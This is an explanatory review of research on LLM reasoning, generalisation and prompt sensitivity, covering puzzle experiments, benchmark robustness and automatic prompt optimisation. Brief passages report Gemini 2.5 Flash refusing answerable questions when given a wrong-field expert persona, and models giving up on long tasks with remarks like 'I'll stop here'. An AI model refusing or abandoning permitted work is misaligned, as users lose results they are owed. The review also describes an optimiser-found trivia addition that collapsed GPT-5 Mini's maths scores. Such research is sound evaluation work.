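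Tower of Hanoi is a familiar puzzle, and Shojaee and colleagues accept that standard programs for it are probably in the training data. Only the length is unusual, so the experiment goes "beyond training" in the mildest sense, by testing harder instances of a known task. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11. They suggest that large river-crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, and acknowledge that it is hard to say which puzzle is harder for a model without knowing its training data.

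Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models had cut their answers short. One output in a replication ended with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, whereas the full list of moves would have taken about 330,000. Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics, but the result is not surprising.

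The new prompt replaced the task with a different one, writing a short program that appears in many textbooks, and contained no method or part of the answer. The models' success shows that they had learned the algorithm, which is evidence against the idea that they had no solution. Their success is not evidence of generalisation, because they could have memorised the program. Nor does it show that they could carry out the algorithm by hand.

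Output limits do not explain the original failures either. By Lawsen's own estimate, the moves for 12 or 13 disks fit within 64,000 tokens, and the collapse came well before the puzzles reached that size. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 for eight disks.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measures how often six models gave up. The researchers used other language models to search the six models' chains of thought for remarks that the full answer would be too long to write, and counted a failure as giving up if the chain of thought contained such remarks.

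| Model | Solved, 8 disks | Solved, 10 disks | Share of all failures that were giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61% | 22% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 16% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41% | 8% | 73% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 34% | 7% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 5% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 3% | 5% |

Lawsen's explanation fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two of the main models in Apple's study, but not Gemini 2.5 Flash, which almost never gave up and still scored lowest. The percentages are rough, since the automatic judges agreed only moderately with human readers, who also agreed only moderately with each other. Output limits did cause some failures at 12 disks. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that Claude models need about 25 tokens per move, so the answer would take about 102,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000.

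They then fine-tuned a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such remarks. On seven-disk puzzles, a size left out of the fine-tuning, the rate of giving up fell from 63% to 34%. Accuracy rose only from one to two of 30 puzzles (3.3% to 6.7%), so giving up was not the main reason this model failed to solve them.

Another way to remove the problem of length is to ask for only a few moves at a time. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting each request from the position where the last one ended. The requests supplied no method, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks onwards and often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

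The river-crossing puzzle had a simpler flaw, which was that some cases were impossible. Actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat with three seats, yet Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had scored models as failing such cases. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. The prompt supplied only the task, so the success was the model's own. However, this version is easy despite its size, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the same trip can be repeated. The model struggled most with five pairs and three seats. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the impossible cases and point out that the models they tested mostly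 failed with three or more pairs.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, instead explain the collapse as a build-up of small errors. They shuffled the labels on ten disks so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and gave the models a complete rule. At move $n$, the position of the last 1 in the binary form of $n$, counting from the right, determines which disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. The models no longer had to find a solution, but their accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

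Their formula for the accuracy $a$ on a task of length $c$ is

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ the incomplete gamma function. The number $r$ measures how noisy the model's attention is, and $q$ is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When $q = 2$, the formula simplifies to $1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. With $r = 0.0001$, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Gradually accumulating noise can therefore look like a sudden loss of ability.

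The formula fitted the Tower of Hanoi results for all three models that Raju and Netrapalli tested. This weakens the argument that a collapse in accuracy shows a model cannot reason. The fit does not prove the mechanism, however, because they chose $r$ and $q$ separately for each model and task, and the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition.

The formula also suggests that a prompt can help by making the right tokens easier to pick out. Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn numbers into polynomials before multiplying them, so that 7869 became $7x^3 + 8x^2 + 6x + 9$, which labels each digit with its place. The prompt supplied this method, but Flash still did the arithmetic, and it multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with a plain prompt.

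If small errors are the problem, a harness should be able to catch them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the small model GPT-4.1-mini to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move and the resulting position. The harness repeated each call until one answer had appeared three more times than any other. It also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were wrong more often.

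Suppose each answer is right with probability $p$, there is only one competing wrong answer, and errors are independent. If the winner needs a lead of $k$ votes, the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}.$$

With $p = 0.999$ and a million steps, the chance of success is practically zero for $k = 1$, about 35% for $k = 2$ and 99.9% for $k = 3$. The prompt supplied the method, while the harness did the bookkeeping and corrected the errors. The success therefore provides little evidence about generalisation, but it shows that a model can perform every step of a task it cannot finish alone.

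Today's models are well ahead of the ones in these experiments. In the blog post *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, Goedecke (2026) reports that newer models will mostly carry out long manual tasks when asked, although they may still give up on open research problems. Testing how well models do such tasks by hand has also become harder, because GPT-5.6 Sol tends to write a program instead. The 2025 results are best read as a record of how reliably those models could follow a long procedure, and they probably understate what current models can do.

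### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver is told, for example, that "a b c" changes to "a b d" and must work out what "i j k" should change to. The dispute over these puzzles began in 2023, when the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on them and on several other kinds of analogy, with no examples in the prompt. They took this as a sign that the model had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

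Critics suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar puzzles in training. *Response* (2023) tested GPT-3 and people on less common variants, such as ones that skip letters. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell went further and changed the order of the alphabet. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse with the altered alphabets, while people did about as well as before, according to *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026).

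Suppose the alphabet runs m, q, a, t, z. If "m q a" changes to "m q t", then "q a t" should change to "q a z", because the last letter moves one place forward. The rule is the same as in the familiar puzzle, but it is harder to apply. A model's training data contains many examples of l following k, but in the new alphabet the model has to find the letter in a list and count forward. A failure could therefore mean that the model missed the analogy or that it miscounted.

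Lewis and Mitchell's *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) included separate questions to check whether the models understood the basics of a new alphabet. These questions help rule out misunderstood instructions as the cause of a model's errors. They are less useful for ruling out counting mistakes, since a model that can name the next letter once may still miscount in a longer puzzle.

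Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* with evidence that models can also generalise to the altered alphabets. According to Long and colleagues, performance improved when the model could run code for operations such as counting. The model still had to work out for itself what had changed and express it as a program, which is reasonable evidence that it had grasped the analogy. But the code did the counting, so the critics were right that GPT-4 could not do the whole task as people do.

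Some current models can solve nearly all problems set in an unfamiliar alphabet. Long and colleagues gave five current models 1,200 problems each in a scrambled alphabet, half using neighbouring letters and half using letters two places apart. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the first kind and 97% of the second. Kimi K3 solved 91% and 85%, while GLM-5.3 solved only 59% and 30%. The second kind is also hard for people, who solved 51.5% of such problems in earlier work by Webb and colleagues.

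The errors also cluster in particular tasks. Qwen3.8-27B solved 63% of the two-place problems overall, but only 3% of those that required it to replace a wrong letter in a sequence, so it would be odd to say that the model either has or lacks "analogical reasoning". Results also vary with reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 solved 89% of the neighbouring-letter problems at its lowest reasoning setting and 99% at its highest.

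The prompt in these tests contained only the task, so GPT-5.4's score is better evidence of generalisation than the earlier result with code. However, Long and colleagues do not report whether the models could run code. They also used a single scrambled alphabet and a test design that Webb and colleagues had published by 2025, so similar puzzles may since have entered the training data.

### Textbook problems in everyday settings

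Altering a task usually changes its difficulty, as the counting problem shows. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) avoids this by retelling the same problem in a new setting. It uses three classic optimisation problems: graph colouring, packing a knapsack, and finding the shortest round trip for a travelling salesman. The goal in graph colouring is to use the fewest colours without giving two connected points the same one. In one retelling, the points are friends, a connection means that two friends used to be a couple, and the colours are birthday parties, but the best grouping stays the same.

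A model that relies on remembered solutions should do better on the textbook version of a problem than on the retold one, while a model that works the problem out should do about equally well on both. Standard models such as GPT-4o usually did better on the textbook version. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, showed no consistent drop, but its scores varied considerably. It found the best answer for 100% of the randomly generated textbook colouring problems and, on average, 97% of the retold ones. For the travelling salesman problem, the figures were 35% and 23%. On some retellings, reasoning models scored more than 20 percentage points lower than on the textbook version.

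Some of these losses may reflect a limited token budget rather than a lack of understanding. Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 of R1's failed attempts at solving problems directly, and 93 had run out of tokens before reaching an answer. R1 often checked the same step several times. It would probably have solved some of these problems with a larger budget, so the scores are an imperfect measure of its ability.

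They also tried two changes that might have closed the gap. One was to name the underlying textbook problem in the prompt as a hint about method, but the gap remained in most conditions. Even without the hint, R1 named the textbook problem in about 70% of cases.

The other change was to have the model write the problem as code for an exact solver. This raised GPT-4o's score on the textbook version of the travelling salesman from 31% to 86%, but its score was then 37 points lower on average for the retellings. The solver did all the optimisation, so the remaining gap must come from translating the story into code. R1 was much better at this translation. On the randomly generated problems, its score fell by an average of under 6 points on the travelling salesman retellings, and it scored slightly higher on the retellings of the other two problems than on their textbook versions.

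In a third type of problem, Duchnowski and colleagues reversed the rule, so that points could share a colour only if they were connected. They adjusted the connections so that the same colouring was still correct. R1's score fell from 100% to 38%. GPT-4o's score, with a worked example and its reasoning included in both prompts, fell from 60% to below 1%. Few of GPT-4o's wrong answers would have been optimal under the original rule, so it had not simply overlooked the change. But the reversal adds some work, because the forbidden pairs are now the ones missing from the list. Without a comparison with people, it is hard to tell how much of the drop reflects dependence on familiar problems.

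### Translating from a grammar book

The models already had most of the knowledge they needed for these puzzles, but to translate a language almost absent from their training, they need the prompt to supply the language itself. Kalamang, spoken in Indonesian New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly appears on the web. In 2023, researchers found that models could translate imperfectly to and from Kalamang when the prompt included material from a grammar book. The models appeared to be learning the language from a description of its rules.

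*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tested this interpretation by separating the book's grammatical explanations from its example sentences and their English translations. Almost all of the improvement came from the example sentences.

A short passage from the book shows the difference. According to the explanation, the ending "-et" turns "leng" ("village") into "lenget" ("villager"), and "=at" marks the object of a sentence. The example is "ma sontum lengetat merengguen", with the parts of each word separated and labelled, and the whole translated as "He gathered the village people". A model can get "lenget" and its meaning from the example without reading the explanation. The examples therefore contain a good deal of grammar too, so the finding does not mean that the models merely looked up words.

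The book in the prompt supplied the words and many of the patterns needed for the answers, but it did not contain translations of the test sentences, so the models still had to recombine what they had read. Reynolds and McDonell's "locating" cannot explain this result, because the models had very little Kalamang to locate, so the examples must have added information. Training probably gave the models a general skill of matching sentences with their translations, which they applied to a language they had not learned.

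The result narrows the original claim. Models can still use knowledge that is only in the prompt, not in their weights, but these models gained much more from examples than from stated rules. Stronger models may gain more from the explanations, especially if they reason at length about which rule applies.

### Environments built from scratch

The organisation ARC Prize runs tests made of new puzzles rather than altered tasks, which always keep something of the original. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive environments whose goals and rules the model has to discover by acting. At least two people without special training have solved each environment.

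ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, the highest ARC-AGI-3 score as of July 2026. The grid-puzzle format of the first two tests has been public for years, so developers have had time to train models on similar puzzles. High scores on these tests show that a model can handle new rules within a familiar kind of puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 prompts provide even less information, because the model must work out what the task is as part of the test.

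ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two earlier models failed. In one environment built around reflection, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but did not commit to it, and went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. Opus 4.7 tended to settle confidently on a wrong theory. The Bayesian account would predict that a model in an unfamiliar setting tries out known games. But GPT-5.5 had also found the right idea, so at least in this case the difficulty was in choosing it and acting on it.

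## Benchmark experiments that change only the prompt

Altering a task often changes its difficulty too, so a cleaner experiment keeps the model and the questions fixed and varies only the text that presents the questions. Some of these experiments change details that should not matter, such as spacing. Others add a well-known technique, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, or use a program to search for the best prompt.

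### Wording and format

The largest recorded swings in score come from older models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews this early work. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues changed only separators, capital letters and spacing, and found equivalent formats whose scores differed by up to 76 percentage points. Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9% with the worst one. The 70-billion-parameter model had a higher average score than the 7-billion-parameter one, but its scores varied slightly more from prompt to prompt.

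Those figures are extremes, picked from many combinations of model, task and format. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect more systematically, and its models include two frontier ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It changes the prompts of existing benchmarks in four ways: introducing typos or extra spaces, or deleting common words; padding the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines; adding context such as a persona or an emotional phrase; and having GPT-4o paraphrase the question. A language model checked samples of the altered prompts and judged that 99.8% kept all the information needed to answer.

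The table gives the percentage points each model lost to the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
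| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding lowered the two frontier models' scores much less than the small Llama model's, but damaged words lowered them about as much as they lowered the other models' scores. Each figure comes from the worst change of its kind, so a typical change lowers scores less. Typos alone, for example, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2% on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects. It is debatable whether a question with missing words is still the same question, since people also find such text harder to read. Padding and paraphrase are closer to the choices evaluators make when they write a prompt.

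Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt and how much from the questions. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model answers a question correctly under some version of the prompt and 0 if not. For question $i$, let $p_i$ be the share of versions under which the model is right. The total variance then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{question}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]}_{\text{prompt}}.$$

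Suppose a model always gets six of ten questions right, always gets two wrong, and gets the last two right under half of the prompt versions. Its average score is 70% and the total variance is 0.21. The two unstable questions contribute 0.05 of that, so the prompt accounts for about 24% of the variance.

The prompt's share was roughly half for most of the open-weight models (those anyone can download) and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. These shares are upper limits because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, and a model can give different answers to an identical prompt.

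A high share can also mean that the model was guessing. If a model picks at random among four options, its answers to every question switch between right and wrong as the prompt changes, and nearly all of the variance is attributed to the prompt. Romanou and colleagues found high shares on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They suggest that models have become about equally competent on these tests and now differ only in robustness. On GPQA, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation, since the questions are very hard and the prompt asked for only a letter.

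The prompt can matter a lot for single answers even though most of the average losses are only a few points, because the effects on individual questions largely cancel out. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, 100 times per prompt. Replacing "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" changed accuracy on some questions by up to 60 points. Accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others, and the difference disappeared over the whole test. Removing the instruction on how to format the answer did lower the overall score.

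Sadrieh found a similar pattern in four open models. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the pairing of a phrasing with an example, and almost no phrasing was consistently best or worst. So even when a model is very sensitive to wording, there may be no wording that works well in general.

### Why equivalent prompts give different answers

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose a mechanism. A language model represents a prompt internally as a vector $h$, a long list of numbers that each layer transforms, and calculates the probability $\pi(y)$ of the next token $y$ from it. Take two prompts with the same meaning, and let $\Delta h$ be the difference between their vectors. If the difference is small, the model behaves almost like a straight line between them, which is what a first-order Taylor expansion assumes. The change in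 the log probability of the right answer then has an approximate ceiling:

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y)| \;\lesssim\; \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y)\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|.$$

The first factor is how steeply the answer depends on the vector, and the second is how far apart the two vectors are. The probability can change by only about 10% if the product of the two factors is 0.1, but by a factor of 20 if it is 3.

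An image classifier moves its vectors for pictures of the same kind of object closer together over most of its layers. Liu and Chu found that language models move the vectors for equivalent prompts further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between these vectors grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. When Liu and Chu forced the two vectors to be identical at one layer, the model became less sensitive to wording.

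This makes sense because a model pretrained to predict text needs to keep track of spelling and style, as in Sabeti's fan-fiction stories, while an image classifier can ignore everything about a picture except what it shows.

The evidence for the mechanism is still fairly weak. A high upper bound on how much the answer can change does not cause a large change. The approximation is also least reliable when the vectors are far apart, which is the case that matters. The intervention provides limited evidence because making two internal states identical tends to make the outputs more alike, whatever originally made them differ. The largest model Liu and Chu tested had 4 billion weights, so the pattern may differ in frontier models.

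### Named techniques

Papers that introduce a prompting technique usually report a gain, but each uses its own models, wording and scoring rule. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared eight techniques under one set of rules. They used about 4,300 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets, covering subjects such as medicine, physics and industrial sensors. They ran 480,927 evaluations on 27 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. They tested twelve configurations with all eight techniques and the rest with only the direct prompt, which asks for the letter of the answer.

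Eight of those twelve were models such as Llama and Mistral, run with no request for reasoning beyond the prompt itself. The other four were reasoning models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families. The table gives the accuracy with the direct prompt and how many percentage points each other technique raised or lowered it.

| Technique | No reasoning requested | Reasoning already on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 48.27% | 70.84% |
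| Make up similar problems first | +4.69 | −0.37 |
| Make a plan, then solve | +4.61 | −0.51 |
| Think step by step | +4.41 | −0.14 |
| Step by step, as a reliability engineer | +4.25 | −0.50 |
| Step by step, with inductive reasoning | +3.92 | −0.17 |
| Write a background document first | −1.09 | −2.95 |
| Repeat the prompt | −1.15 | −0.39 |

In the first group, all five techniques that ask the model to work through the problem before answering helped, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The elaborate versions were no better than a plain "think step by step". In the second group, none of the techniques helped, and having the model write its own background document clearly hurt performance.

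The two groups contain different models, so differences between the models could explain part of the contrast. Preet and colleagues also tested the same model with reasoning on and off, using the direct prompt. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's score by 12.74 points, from 61.20% to 73.94%, but raised Claude Sonnet 4's by only 2.10 points. Allowing eight times as much reasoning added at most another 2.10 points for any of the four models compared, probably because the models used only 7% to 20% of the larger allowance.

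The simplest explanation is that the prompt and the setting both let the model work on the problem before committing to an answer, so having both is no better than having one. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. If the baseline prompt allows only a letter as the answer, many models can't write out the working they otherwise would.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested the prompt "Think step by step" on GPQA Diamond, with 25 runs per question. It raised average accuracy by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with telling the model to answer directly. For the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, it raised accuracy by about 3% and made answers take 20% to 80% longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell slightly.

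Written reasoning can also make a model less consistent. With the step-by-step prompt, the share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in all 25 runs fell by 17.2%. Occasional errors are enough to cause this. If the chance of a right answer drops from 100% to 97% per run, the chance of 25 right answers in a row drops to 47%.

The averages combine subject areas where prompting has very different effects. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which pools results from over 100 papers, finds that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, chain of thought made almost no difference to accuracy unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

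Telling a model that it is an expert, which several AI companies recommend in their guides, seems to do even less. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six models and found no expert persona that reliably raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond. On a second test, only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved. Some personas backfired. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told it was an expert in the wrong field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 runs, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant knowledge. The only persona that significantly raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond was a confused young child, and it did so on only one model. That could well be chance, given how many combinations were tried.

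Every comparison of this kind calls for caution because measured accuracy can depend on which answer in the output is scored. One technique in *ReasonLab* has the model make up similar problems first, and the model often answers those too, in the same format as its final answer. Preet and colleagues' software therefore reads the last answer in the output. Reading the first would have changed the technique's measured accuracy by more than 30 points, over six times the gain they report for it. They also used each technique's published template without adapting it to the model, so a careful user might get somewhat better results.

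### How techniques age

If developers train models to do what a prompting technique was used to elicit, the technique should lose its value in later versions. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested this on 195 Python programming tasks with an older and a newer model from each of three families.

The results in the GPT family partly fit the prediction. Adding two examples of inputs and outputs raised the number of tasks GPT-3.5 Turbo solved by about 10%, from roughly 82 to 90, but raised GPT-4o's by only about 3%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly hurt both. Contrastive chain of thought, which shows the model correct worked examples alongside deliberately scrambled ones, helped both models by similar amounts, about 8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 9% for GPT-4o.

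The trend was the opposite in the Qwen family, where examples made the older Qwen2 worse and the newer Qwen2.5 slightly better, perhaps because the newer model was better at using them. For Mistral, step-by-step prompting produced a gain of 10% in the older model and a loss of about 4% in the newer one. However, the newer model had 123 billion weights and the older one 7 billion, so this comparison is as much about size as about age.

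Many of these differences amount to fewer than ten tasks, and all six models date from 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models were common, so any single figure is weak evidence. Still, the GPT results suggest that training can make general advice unnecessary, but that a model may still need information about the particular task.

### Prompts found by automatic search

A technique applies the same words to every task. Automatic search instead tailors the prompt to one task by trying many versions and keeping those that score well. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a widely used method, which works as follows:

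1. Start with a short prompt and two sets of practice questions, one for learning from mistakes and one for comparing prompts.
2. Choose a prompt to improve. The program keeps every prompt that scores best on at least one comparison question, unless another prompt dominates it overall. It then picks one at random, favouring those that lead on more questions.
3. Run the chosen prompt on a few of the learning questions and save the model's reasoning, along with any error messages or other feedback.
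4. Show a language model the prompt, these records and the scores, and ask it to work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
5. If the new prompt does better on the same few questions, score it on all the comparison questions and add it to the pool. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the comparison questions.

The second step keeps the search from getting stuck. A prompt with a mediocre average score may contain the only idea that works on a few hard questions, and keeping it lets later versions build on that idea. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points from always improving the current best prompt.

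Agrawal and colleagues then tested the winning prompts on questions the search had not used. For GPT-4.1 Mini, average accuracy over six tasks rose from 53.0% to 65.2%. The largest gain was from 38% to 69% on HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from several documents. Gains on the other five tasks ranged from about 5 to 16 points. For Qwen3 8B, prompt search raised the average by 9.6 points. Reinforcement learning raised it by 3.7 points with several times as many practice runs, but did better than prompt search on competition mathematics.

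The starting prompts were very bare, which made large gains easier. For one step of HotpotQA, the original prompt contained only an instruction to produce a search query from a question and a summary. The optimised prompt included the purpose of the query, which was to find documents the first search had missed, and advice on how to find them. A competent person would probably have included much of this from the start. The gain is real, but it mostly shows the effect of explaining the task.

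Small tests can also make one method look better than another by luck. Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, ran the prompts published by Agrawal and colleagues five times each on GPT-4.1 Mini. On a test of following instructions, GEPA had originally scored 52.7%, against 49.2% for an older method, MIPROv2. In the new runs, GEPA's prompts scored 50.8% and MIPROv2's scored 51.6%, with overlapping margins of error.

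Dumitrescu and colleagues also built a simpler search, in which a single AI agent examines failures and revises one prompt over several rounds. It matched or beat GEPA on most of the public benchmarks. When GPT-5 wrote the prompts, removing its tools for examining failures made little difference on those benchmarks but made results substantially worse on business tasks such as processing insurance claims. They suspect that GPT-5 had learned about the public benchmarks in training and wrote that knowledge into the prompts. If so, some of the smaller model's apparent improvement from better elicitation came from knowledge supplied by the larger model.

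Prompt search helps newer models less, though results vary by task. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports no statistically significant gain in accuracy from a structured form of prompt search on frontier reasoning models. But on a financial analysis task, GEPA's free-form rewriting raised GPT-6's score by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) applied six search methods to eight models on chess puzzles. Performance improved for some combinations of method and model, stayed the same for others and got worse for the rest.

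Even a clear gain in score may have little to do with a model's ability. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on 250 mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The winning prompt instructed the model to output only the final answer in a box, with no explanation after its reasoning. This instruction contains no mathematics, so the score may have risen because the model presented its answers more cleanly.

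A prompt search can fail by fitting the practice questions too closely. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a run on competition mathematics in which added hints raised accuracy on the practice problems from 60% to 66.7%. The new prompt scored 50.2% on separate validation problems, slightly below the original's 51.1%. *p1* (2026) attributes part of the trouble to the variety of such problems, which leaves too weak a signal about which changes help. Its method did better when trained on two well-chosen problems than on the full set.

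Agrawal and colleagues also used their search to find additions that would lower the score without contradicting the task. They found that a prompt with harmless trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. The drop is therefore poor evidence about the model's mathematical ability, but a scoring program would have recorded it as failure to solve the problems.

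### Whether optimised prompts work on other models

If the best prompt for one model also suits others, evaluators can search for it once and reuse it. In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) tested this with a simplified version of GEPA. They optimised prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 on GPQA Diamond and on algebra proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, then gave the same prompts to three other models. The table shows the percentage of algebra problems each model proved.

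| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed hand-written prompt | Prompt optimised for DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.1 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 47.2 | 61.1 |
| GLM 5 | 91.7 | 97.2 | 94.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6 | 52.8 | 50.0 |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that optimised prompts rely on habits specific to one model and do not transfer reliably, but their data give only modest support for this. Every score is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests 36 problems per benchmark. The optimised prompt therefore lost to the hand-written one by a single problem on GLM 5 and Claude, and it beat the simple prompt on all four models. On GPQA Diamond, it improved no model's score over the simple prompt by more than one question.

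Agrawal and colleagues found much better transfer. Prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, about three-quarters of the gain from prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The difference probably comes from what the prompts contain. An explanation of what a search query should achieve is useful to any model that lacks it, whereas advice on proof tactics helps only a model that doesn't already use them.

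*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that prompt changes which help on one benchmark often fail on another. The paper found this with several search methods and models.

### Small average gains and close rankings

The technique studies and *Brittlebench* measure different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether prompts still matter. Both start from a clean prompt, but Preet and colleagues look for an average improvement, which is roughly zero for models that already reason, while Romanou and colleagues look for the most harmful change. A model that gains little on average from changes to a clean prompt can easily lose several points from the most harmful one.

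A difference of several points matters when models have similar scores. In *ReasonLab*, four configurations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning on scored between 72.5% and 73.9%, a range of 1.4 points, which is less than Claude Opus 4.5 lost on MMLU from typos alone. In *Brittlebench*, a single change of format often reordered the open-weight models.

It is unclear how much reasoning protects a model from such changes. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write out its reasoning, its accuracy rose, but the loss from damaged words shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. They did not test a model with full reasoning switched on, which might do better.

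Generic encouragement to reason no longer helps current models much on multiple-choice questions. Stating the task and the answer format precisely still helps, as does supplying facts the model lacks. The gains on financial analysis and business tasks are consistent with this, since companies' internal procedures are unlikely to be in the training data.

### Long and open-ended work

Almost all of this evidence comes from short questions with known answers. *ReasonLab* contains only multiple-choice questions. *Brittlebench* adds school-level mathematics and short programs. The longest tasks in any of these studies are probably the business workflows in Dumitrescu and colleagues' study. None of the experiments measures how a prompt affects several days of programming or an attempt at an unsolved problem.

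Small effects of a prompt could grow over a long task. Suppose a project takes 200 steps, each of which must succeed, and a better prompt raises the chance of success per step from 99% to 99.5%. The difference would be hard to detect on a benchmark of single steps, but the chance of completing the project would rise from 13% to 37%. The effects could also shrink, because a long task gives a model that checks its own work more opportunities to recover from a poor start.

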